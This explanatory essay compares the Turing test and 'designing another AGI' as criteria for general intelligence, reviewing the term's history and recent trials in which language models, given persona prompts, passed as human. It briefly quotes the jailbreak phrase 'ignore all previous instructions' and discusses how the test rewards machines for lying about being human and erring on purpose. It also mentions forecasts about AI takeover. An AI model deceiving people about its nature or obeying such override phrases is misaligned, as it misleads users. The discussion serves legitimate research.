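# Designing another AGI or passing as human in conversation: two criteria for artificial general intelligence compared

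## The two criteria and what a criterion has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the breadth of ability of a human mind. Unlike a program that only plays chess, an AGI could also do bookkeeping, plan a journey and learn work its makers never anticipated. People agree on little beyond this rough idea. Those who want to say whether a given machine is an AGI therefore propose criteria, which are things a machine could do that would let anyone recognise it as an AGI without first settling what intelligence is. One proposal, which goes back to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, is that a system is an AGI if people cannot tell it from a human in conversation. Another, which circulates mostly in informal argument, is that a system is an AGI if it can design another AGI.

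### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned of arms races between states with automated weapons factories. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that at least match the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people in almost any phase of industrial or military work, from running a mine to planning a battle. He did not care whether they were conscious. He also discussed the likelihood that such systems would engineer their own improvements, but he treated this as a possible result of reaching the human level, not as part of its definition.

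The term reached computer science by another route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Goertzel recalls that their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. By his account, Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, came up with "artificial general intelligence". Peter Voss, another AI researcher, remembers choosing the term together with Goertzel and Legg, according to the blog post *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019). Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

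The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that every existing system was "weak", which Goertzel thought needlessly insulting to their builders. Philosophers also already used the term for a thesis associated with John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of echoing the *g* factor, the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel admitted that this word was also a problem, because no real system will ever be totally general.

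The new name also reflected a quarrel among AI researchers. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as the chess at which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as a pejorative that separated people doing supposedly meaningful work from everyone else. Some of the dismissed work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance the field.

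### Why the vagueness matters

Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, complains that AGI has become "something of a Rorschach test", and himself settles on an "artificial scientist". His complaint fairly describes the literature, and the vagueness causes problems when people try to predict when AGI will arrive. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey in which the experts' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116. The dates have aged, but they are 69 years apart for two descriptions that sound almost alike to a casual reader, and a headline about "when AGI will arrive" could have used either.

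Disputes about whether AGI already exists have the same problem. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, arguing that people could still do useful cognitive work that the model could not, such as managing a profitable vending machine. She added that this was not the most interesting fight to have, and that she tries to avoid the term "AGI".

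Aguilera Briones tested a stylised version of Ball's kind of claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against the main families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance and failed under three other families. It was undecided under the economic definition, for lack of evidence about replaced labour, and got no yes-or-no answer under the position that rejects such verdicts altogether. One person did the scoring, and nobody else has repeated it yet. Still, more facts about the systems would not have removed the disagreement, because the families define AGI by different achievements.

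Declaring that AGI has arrived can also change a company's valuation, and some contracts and regulations make rights or duties depend on it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that writing a regulation that fits all the definitions of AGI at once is "simply impossible".

### The wording of the two criteria

The two proposals, each in one sentence, are these:

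- The conversational criterion: a system is an AGI if judges cannot tell it from a human by talking with it.
- The design criterion: a system is an AGI if it can design another AGI.

A Turing test is any concrete trial of the conversational criterion. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the Turing test as perhaps the best-known attempt to make an AGI-like concept measurable.

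The design criterion has no comparable founding paper or established originator. I. J. Good made a related argument in 1965, that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, but he was predicting what such a machine would do. The mathematician Samuel Allen Alexander comes closer to the criterion in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020). He supposes that people can write an AGI and reasons that a machine at least as clever as they are could do the same, so "an AGI should be capable of writing AGIs". He meant this as the starting point of a mathematical theory of machines that create machines, not as a test. He also starts with an AGI and concludes that it could write another, whereas the design criterion treats the ability to design an AGI as sufficient for being one.

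Neither criterion can be applied as worded, because each leaves unstated some choices that largely determine the verdict. Aguilera Briones makes this point about phrases like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which leave unstated the choice of humans, tasks and conditions.

The conversational criterion requires someone to fix the length of the conversation. Five minutes of pleasantries leave most of a mind unexamined, while two hours would let a judge teach the system an invented game and then play it. Someone also has to choose the judges, since a specialist in the failures of language models will ask very different questions from a passer-by. The "human" might be an articulate adult, a child or somebody typing in a second language, and might be trying hard to seem human or not trying at all. "Cannot tell" also needs a numerical threshold. *What is AGI?*, published in 2013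 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, specifies some of these terms by describing the likely conditions for the top award of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition. A program would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute free conversation, and handle sound and pictures as well as words.

The design criterion leaves more unspecified than the conversation criterion does. Human engineers use computers, libraries, colleagues and other AI systems, so the design criterion needs a rule for how much of this help a candidate may use before the design no longer counts as its own. It also needs a rule for what the candidate may know at the start. A system that has its own code can submit a copy of itself, which is self-replication, or making a working copy without changing the design. Anyone who wants to count only successor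 design, meaning the design of a new system that the designer intends to be at least as capable as itself, has to specify that in the rule.

A short program that prints every possible program, one after another, will eventually print an AGI if any program is one, but it cannot identify which one. So the rule must either limit the number of attempts or require the designer to choose one.

Someone must then certify that the resulting machine is an AGI. The certifier needs an anchor test, an independent test of general intelligence that can be applied to the new machine. Others must also have reason to trust the certifier. If a company profits from a particular verdict, the independence of its criterion is compromised, though the criterion is not false for that reason, as Aguilera Briones says.

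### Definitions, tests and milestones

People use criteria like these as definitions, tests or milestones, often without saying which. Learning to drive illustrates the difference. A definition fixes what a term means, and a competent driver can be defined as someone who can handle a car safely in ordinary traffic. Passing the driving test is evidence that a particular learner meets that definition. Getting the licence is a milestone, an event worth dating because other things change with it, such as the insurance and who takes the children to school.

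The literature on AGI has examples of each. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, defines an AGI as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain principles, whose content Xu leaves to further argument. An examiner could do little with this definition, but Xu did not write it for examiners. Others treat tests purely as evidence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", which concludes that current language models already qualify as AGI.

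Cotra would rather forecast a different milestone, the arrival of a self-sufficient population of AI systems, which could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Reaching it depends on more than ability, since systems capable of running their own power stations would not qualify if people had never handed them over. Cotra considers this an advantage because she wants to forecast whether AI systems could take over the world. It would be a defect in a test of whether a machine is intelligent.

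Driving can also illustrate what makes a criterion right. A condition is necessary if everything of the kind in question meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is of that kind. Being able to see the road is necessary for competent driving but far from sufficient. Driving a city taxi for ten years without an accident is almost sufficient, but it is not necessary, because most competent drivers have never driven a taxi.

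A learner who has memorised the streets around the test centre, but could not cope anywhere else, may pass the driving test. This false pass shows that passing is not sufficient for being a good driver. Nor is it necessary, since a good driver may fail out of nervousness in front of the examiner, which is a false fail. For AGI, a false pass is a system without general intelligence that meets the criterion, and a false fail is a generally intelligent system that does not.

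Read literally, the "if" in both criteria means only that passing is sufficient for being an AGI. A generally intelligent machine that talks like a machine, or that has no talent for engineering, would contradict neither criterion. In practice, people often also read "if" as "only if" and conclude that a system that fails is not an AGI. The two readings need different evidence. For instance, Alexander's premise that every AGI can write AGIs supports only the "only if" reading. It implies that a system that cannot write AGIs is not an AGI, but not that a system that can write them is one.

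Chess is a well-known example of a criterion that machines met without having general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also cautioned that there might be a trick to chess, one that was very effective but as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. The caution proved the better guide, since the machines that overtook the best human players in the 1990s could do little else. MIRI cites the episode as a reason for humility about every later criterion.

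False fails attract less attention, but critics do raise them, as in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*. MIRI leaned towards a test in which machines sit vocational exams for a long list of important jobs, though it doubted that any single human could pass them all. Xu's work gives a subtler example of an inadequate condition. Some researchers take "general" to mean able to solve a wide range of problems. Xu accepts this ability as necessary but not sufficient, because programmers might have told the machine how to solve each problem, in which case it would have breadth without having learned anything.

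### Measuring as a way of defining

A more radical response to the trouble over definitions is to let the test be the definition. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic account of this idea in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had shown that physicists did not know what they meant by calling two distant events simultaneous until they said how they would check. Bridgman extended this lesson to all concepts, arguing that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it. To define length, for example, one describes how to measure it by laying a rigid rod against the object, marking where the rod ends, moving it along and counting. A definition that gives a concept its meaning through a measurement procedure is called an operational definition.

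Bridgman accepted an awkward consequence of this idea. Nobody can lay rods from here to the Moon, so astronomers work out that distance with light and geometry. The operations are different, so strictly speaking the concept is different too, even though it has the same name. Physicists are entitled to use a single word because the procedures agree wherever people can carry out both. Justifying a single word for temperature took more work. Mercury and alcohol thermometers marked at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree slightly in between, and physicists needed a theory of heat to define a scale that does not depend on the liquid in the tube.

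Intelligence is harder because the procedures for measuring it do not agree even roughly, and there is no accepted theory for deciding which of them to correct. Aguilera Briones compares three prominent recent proposals, which measure performance across tasks, likeness to the mental profile of an educated adult, and efficiency in learning something new, and concludes that these are three different quantities rather than rival estimates of one. Some psychologists doubt that there is any such quantity to measure. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural", since different problems call for different abilities and these can conflict. Young children, for example, plan badly for much the same reason that they learn fast and flexibly.

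A rough procedure may still work for people, because those who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so an examiner can infer a lot from a short test. Mitchell objects to giving machines the bar exam or the SAT, a college admission test, because this inference has no such support for machines. A machine may be unable to do things that a person with the same score could do. The same doubt applies to conversation. An hour of good conversation with a person is fair evidence of many other abilities, but we base that judgement entirely on experience of talking to people.

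If the conversational criterion is an operational definition in Bridgman's strict sense, it cannot have false passes, because passing is all that "AGI" then means. Anyone who objects that a machine that passes is not really intelligent has some other idea of intelligence in mind and is using the conversation as a test for it. The design criterion does not define "AGI" in this way, because its procedure ends with somebody examining the new machine to see whether it is an AGI, which requires already knowing what the word means.

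## Turing's imitation game and what the trials have found

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He thought that defining "machine" and "think" by common usage would reduce the question to an opinion survey, which he called absurd, so he replaced it with a question about a party game. Later in the paper, he dismissed the original question as "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

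### The game of 1950

Turing first describes the game with three people and no machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y, puts typed questions to each and must then say which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth.

A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. His criterion therefore compares two error rates. If men fool the interrogator in 40 games out of 100, the machine must do so in about 40 as well. Turing named no figure, and on this wording he did not need one, because the men's results would supply it.

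Turing was less clear about whom the machine should imitate. When he restates the question later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so both hidden players may be pretending to be a woman. Most later experimenters have used a simpler game, in which the interrogator knows that one hidden player is a machine and the other a person, and has to identify the person.

The players and the interrogator exchange typed messages, which hide the players' looks and voices but allow questions on almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. In his example, the answer to the sum comes after half a minute and is wrong by 100, as a person's might be. The interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations, so a player can boast of being strong without having to prove it.

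Turing conceded that the odds might be weighted against the machine. Slow arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a computer, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail to pass as human. He called this objection "a very strong one". His only answer was that it would not matter if a machine could play the game well anyway. He thus accepted that a thinking machine could fail the game, and relied only on success in it.

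### The forecast and the supposed pass mark

Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

Turing offered the five minutes and the 70% as a prediction, although people often quote them as the conditions for passing. He introduced them with the words "I believe", alongside another prediction that by the end of the century educated people would talk of thinking machines without expecting contradiction, and he defended both as useful conjectures. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, also read the figures as a prediction separate from the criterion. But *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that later writers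 have often taken a figure between two-thirds and 70% as the benchmark. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old from Odesa writing in his second language, convinced 33% of the judges at a competition that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed.

Seventy percent is a lenient pass mark. An interrogator choosing between two players would be right half the time by guessing, so one who is right 70% of the time can usually tell the machine from the person. The figure makes sense as a forecast of how far engineers would have got by 2000.

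### One hidden player or two

The longest-running series of trials was the Loebner Prize, which began in 1991 and ended in 2019, after the death of its sponsor, Hugh Loebner. Until 1995, the organisers confined each conversation to a single topic. They allowed five minutes per conversation in 2003 and more than twenty between 2004 and 2007. Each year, the program that the judges found most human won a bronze medal, even if it fooled nobody. No program ever won the silver medal, for text alone, or the gold, which also required sound and pictures. The first winner succeeded partly by imitating human typing errors. Later judges included philosophers, computer scientists and journalists, and the programs deceived some of them too.

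Many online trials have used a simpler two-party format, in which the judge chats with one hidden partner and then decides whether it was a person or a machine. In a game called Human or Not?, more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats like this. According to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), they judged correctly 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

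In a two-party test, a suspicious judge who calls every partner a machine will catch all the machines, so researchers also have to measure how often judges accept real people. In the two-party trial reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with the best of the prompts, the written instructions given to the model. The same judges accepted real people 66% of the time, about 16 percentage points more often.

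Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, both then cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, later ran another two-party study with two colleagues, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and its successor GPT-4o 77% of the time. They suggest in the abstract that, on some interpretations, this was the first robust pass of a two-party test.

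The three-party format is closer to Turing's. The interrogator talks to a machine and a person in parallel and has to decide which is the person. This is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare the two directly and doesn't have to guess how common machines are. In three-party trials with older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments

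Jones and Bergen circulated their first three-party results in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer experiment. The first two experiments differed mainly in their participants. One used 126 psychology undergraduates at San Diego, and the other used 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

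Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human "witness" whom the interrogator had to identify. The interrogator saw a split screen like a messaging app, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and could write to both for up to five minutes. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the AI system's replies in proportion to the length of the reply and of the message before it. The interrogator then chose which of the two seemed human and gave a confidence level and a reason. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

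The main candidates were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each tested with two kinds of prompt. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included background such as recent news and the instructions given to the human players. The "persona" prompt added an instruction to play a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

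The experiment also included GPT-4o, with the basic prompt only, and ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA looks for keywords in what the user types and uses fixed rules to turn them into questions or stock remarks. It was included as a check on the interrogators. If they could not pick out even ELIZA, their failure to pick out GPT-4.5 would show only that they were inattentive or that the set-up was too crude.

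The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which interrogators chose it over the real person.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
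| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The supposed 70% pass mark is also a low bar, as the ELIZA results show. Prolific interrogators correctly identified the human in 53 of their 73 games against ELIZA, or 73%, so a program from the 1960s came within three points of "passing". Some of those who judged ELIZA to be the human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, with one explaining, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

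The persona made a large difference. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes. Jones and Bergen still count the result as a pass, arguing that every AI system needs some instructions and that further training could build in the same behaviour without a prompt. This seems right for the question of whether a machine can pass, though the people who chose the persona deserve part of the credit.

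The interrogators used small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" that sometimes makes a language model drop its role. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with.

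### What 73% means

In the three-party game, an interrogator who could only guess would take the machine for the human half the time, so a 50% win rate means that interrogators cannot tell the machine from a person. Interrogators could clearly tell ELIZA from a person, since it won 23% of the time and they identified the human in the other 77%.

A win rate of 73% is also far from the 50% expected from guessing. Anyone who knew of the tendency in advance could have reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 and been right 73% of the time. The conversations must therefore have contained cues that separated the model from the people, which the interrogators misinterpreted. GPT-4.5's win rate was 23 points above 50% and ELIZA's was 27 points below, so by this measure the two were almost equally distinguishable from humans. Interrogators received no feedback between rounds, so they had no way to discover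 their mistake.

For this reason *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that the best possible imitator should not exceed 50%. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers. If two real people competed as witnesses, the livelier one might well win most of the time, but nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played a slangy 19-year-old.

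Deciding between these views would require knowing how much individual win rates vary when people compete with one another. If some people regularly beat their peers 73% of the time, GPT-4.5 falls within the human range. The experiments did not measure this variation, because every game set a person against a machine. They show that GPT-4.5 could pass for a human in a short chat, but they do not establish the stronger claim that its conversation was indistinguishable from human conversation.

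LLaMa's 56% is an average of two groups, 45% among the undergraduates and 65% on Prolific. The average did not differ significantly from 50%, which looks more like true indistinguishability, but the Prolific figure was significantly above chance. The two groups may have erred in different directions.

Another problem with declaring a pass whenever the win rate is not significantly below 50% is that running fewer games makes passing easier, because a small sample rules out fewer possible true win rates. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won 42% of its 76 Prolific games, which is compatible with a true rate of 50% but also with one of about 31%. Including ELIZA only partly solves this problem. It shows that the interrogators could detect a bad imitator, but not that they were skilled enough, and the sample large enough, to expose a fairly good one.

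### Longer games and other settings

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment in which every game lasted exactly fifteen minutes. 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Both language models passed again with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

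Their lead over the human witnesses was smaller than in the five-minute Prolific games. GPT-5 cannot be compared directly with GPT-4.5, but LLaMa was the same model with the same persona, and its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. With roughly 150 games in each condition, chance could easily produce a drop of that size. If the drop is real, the extra time helped the interrogators, but only enough to raise their accuracy closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

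Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, moved the test to Finland in May 2026. They expected the machine to fail because Finnish is scarce in the text used to train language models and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. They also dealt with the persona problem in a new way, by having OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt from the description of the experiment that the human players received. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

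The model passed, as only 17 of the 36 judges identified the human correctly, while 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better. The result weakens Bergen's suggestion that models need people to tell them how to seem human, at least for this newer model.

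The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each participant judged one game while answering questions in another, and judges asked only about five questions on average. Each conversation therefore contained about as many messages as a five-minute chat in San Diego. With only 36 judges, the result does not exclude a true accuracy of about two-thirds.

In Wellyanto and colleagues' version, the machine has to pass as a particular person to judges who know that person. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it chat with the researcher's friends and colleagues for up to ten minutes. The judges chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also impersonating the researcher, and the judges chose the system in seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance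 in samples this small. The rules also barred judges from asking about shared memories unrelated to the set topic, which would have been the most obvious way to expose an impostor.

Machines have done worse in speech than in text, and all the published passes are in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test of systems that listen and talk, in which human judges correctly classified about 73% of all dialogues and 84% of those between a person and a machine.

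### The long, expert test

Critics of the five-minute format have written down what they would accept instead. The most exact version is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). It sets three conditions:

- Long: the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- Informed: every judge, and every human competing with the AI, has an expert-level understanding of current AI systems and of how they fail.
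- Adversarial: the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, and the human competitors try in good faith to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. With five competitors, 20% is one person, so at least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least one of the five.

This threshold is lenient, because the AI can pass even if half the judges name it the least human of the six participants. If it were indistinguishable from the five people, chance would lead only one judge in six to pick it. With a single human competitor, the same rule amounts to the 50% standard of the three-party game. The Metaculus test is demanding instead because of its length and the expertise of its judges and human competitors. The competitors matter as much as the judges, since people who know how language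 models fail can deliberately do what a model would find hard.

An older bet has similar conditions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wagered against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the rules quoted in Mantic's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview one computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours per trial. The rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* require at least three such trials, each ending in a vote. Three trials would take 72 hours of interviews, less than the 99 hours of play in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute experiment, so interviewing time is not much of an obstacle. But they would yield only nine judges' votes, which is very little statistical evidence for so much effort.

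Nobody appears to have published a trial that meets the Metaculus conditions, and Kurzweil's bet is undecided. Metaculus forecasters have predicted that an AI will first pass the long, informed, adversarial test in May 2029. On a separate question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

It is hard to say how much expert judges would change the outcome. In their 2023 two-party study, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting them. In the later three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect. Both studies used ordinary participants, few of whom probably had the expertise that Metaculus requires. Jones and Bergen propose trials with specialists in AI or psychology, conversations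 of an hour or more, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback. Stronger models are now available than those that passed the shorter tests, so the lack of a long expert trial is no reason to think that a current system would fail one.

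## Whether passing as human shows general intelligence

Suppose a machine did pass the two-hour test before expert judges. The case for calling it an AGI rests on three premises:

- Conversation can reach any subject. Turing chose questions and answers because they suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".
- The judge may ask anything, so the machine cannot prepare for particular questions.
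- People credit one another with minds on the same kind of evidence, since nobody can look into another person's thoughts.

If all three hold, anyone who accepts a person's conversation as proof of a mind but rejects the machine's is applying a double standard.

### The argument from conversation

The idea that open-ended conversation is hard to fake is older than computers. Descartes was confident that no machine could answer meaningfully whatever anyone said in its presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that he should therefore have accepted Turing's game as a good test of his view. If only thinking things can answer in this way, a machine that does so is evidence that machines can think.

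A judge can ask about any subject in conversation but can't test every ability that way. Someone can talk knowledgeably about calming a frightened horse without being able to do it, and Turing's rules don't let the judge ask for a practical demonstration. This matters less in mathematics or planning, where giving the right answer is doing the task. The freedom to ask anything also helps only if judges use it. Jones and Bergen's interrogators seldom tested knowledge or reasoning, so the passes in those trials are mainly evidence of skill at small talk.

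The philosopher James Moor relied most on the comparison with other people. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes a 1976 passage in which he says he believes other people think because this belief is part of a theory that explains their actions, and that he could come to know in the same way that a computer thinks. In 2001 Moor defended the Turing test as an inductive test and rejected the common view that it is an operational definition, which would leave no room for later correction. On his reading, a machine that passed a rigorous test would give us good grounds for attributing intelligence to it, but later discoveries could outweigh those grounds, much as a scan can overturn a diagnosis based on symptoms.

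In a 1952 radio discussion that *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes, Turing too said he did not want to define thinking and saw no need to agree on a definition. Proudfoot nevertheless doubts that he shared Moor's view that passing is evidence of what goes on inside the machine. In the same broadcast, his colleague Max Newman said that nobody was allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. But Moor's view can be sound even if Turing did not hold it.

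An inductive argument has to take account of everything we know, and we know different things about people and machines. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made this point with an analogy in a comment on Daily Nous. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that fruit on a grocery shelf grew on a plant, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have worked hard on convincing imitations and that some may be on the shelf. Engineers trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so human-sounding talk from a model is weaker evidence of general intelligence than the same talk from a stranger. It is still useful evidence, since a judge can compensate by asking harder questions. Maudlin, however, would not accept any amount of good output as sufficient, because of a well-known thought experiment about an imaginary machine.

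### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, gives the fullest account of this machine. Block imagines a team that lists every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly, and stores the list in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, and types the fourth line of one of them. To give the machine a consistent character, the team might write every reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

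This machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to the team. To the objection that the same is true of any machine people build, Block replies that a machine given the means to learn and solve problems would make its own puns, whereas a member of the team wrote every pun the lookup machine makes, for that exact point in that conversation. He compares the lookup machine to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board, whose brilliant moves are no evidence of being able to play chess.

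Nobody could build such a machine. By a common estimate that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, English text carries about one bit of information per character. Each additional character therefore roughly doubles the number of plausible texts, and 2,500 characters allow

2²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁵⁰

conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. And 2,500 characters is not much. The median game in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments had eight messages of at most 300 characters each, or 2,400 in all. For a full hour, Block gives a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰, from 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities each.

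Block also describes a smaller machine, which stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's characters multiply the number of branches. If the judge types half of the 2,500 characters, the number of branches falls to 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶. With one branch for every atom in the observable universe, the machine could cover only about 266 characters from the judge, which is less than one full message in those experiments.

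Block knew that the numbers made his machine impossible to build, but thought this irrelevant because he was attacking the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A claim about what a concept means has to hold in every coherent case, so a coherent counterexample refutes it even if it is physically impossible. This seems right, and it defeats the conversational criterion as a strict definition. Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects even this limited conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence.

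Block's example is a much weaker objection to Moor's version, which asks what best explains a pass by an actual machine. A table larger than the universe cannot be the explanation. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), calls memorisation the best argument against tests like Turing's, but concludes that no memorising machine could pass one. The systems that have passed are also far too small to hold such a table. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If each were a branch in Block's table, the table would run out after about 39 characters from the judge, so LLaMa must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

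A machine that passes without storing every possible conversation might still fall short of intelligence. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread questions. He concedes that such tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of conversations the machine must store, which is a good reason to prefer long tests to short ones. On Daily Nous, Maudlin goes further and concludes that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the lookup table example cannot show because language models do not work like lookup tables.

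### Deception and gullible judges

Turing's game rewards a machine for misleading people. However capable a machine is, it fails at once if it truthfully says "no" when asked whether it is human. It improves its chances by making arithmetic mistakes on purpose. Robert French, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the test, concluded in *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (2012) that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them.

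Proudfoot asks why anyone who cared only about behaviour would design a test around deception, when they could give the machine a series of tasks. She answers that Turing thought intelligence depends partly on the observer, as colour does. A thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Similarly, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in a game with no restriction on topics. Turing had written in 1948 that how far we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own outlook and training as on its properties. This reading explains why the game has a judge. It also implies that the Metaculus test is wrong to use AI experts as judges, because they are not average interrogators.

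Average judges, however, are easy to fool. Block recalls that ELIZA needed only about 200 lines of code, and that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thinks it is silly to let whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its interrogators are. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and two colleagues make the same complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, citing Eugene Goostman as a program that exploited superficial cues and inexpert judges.

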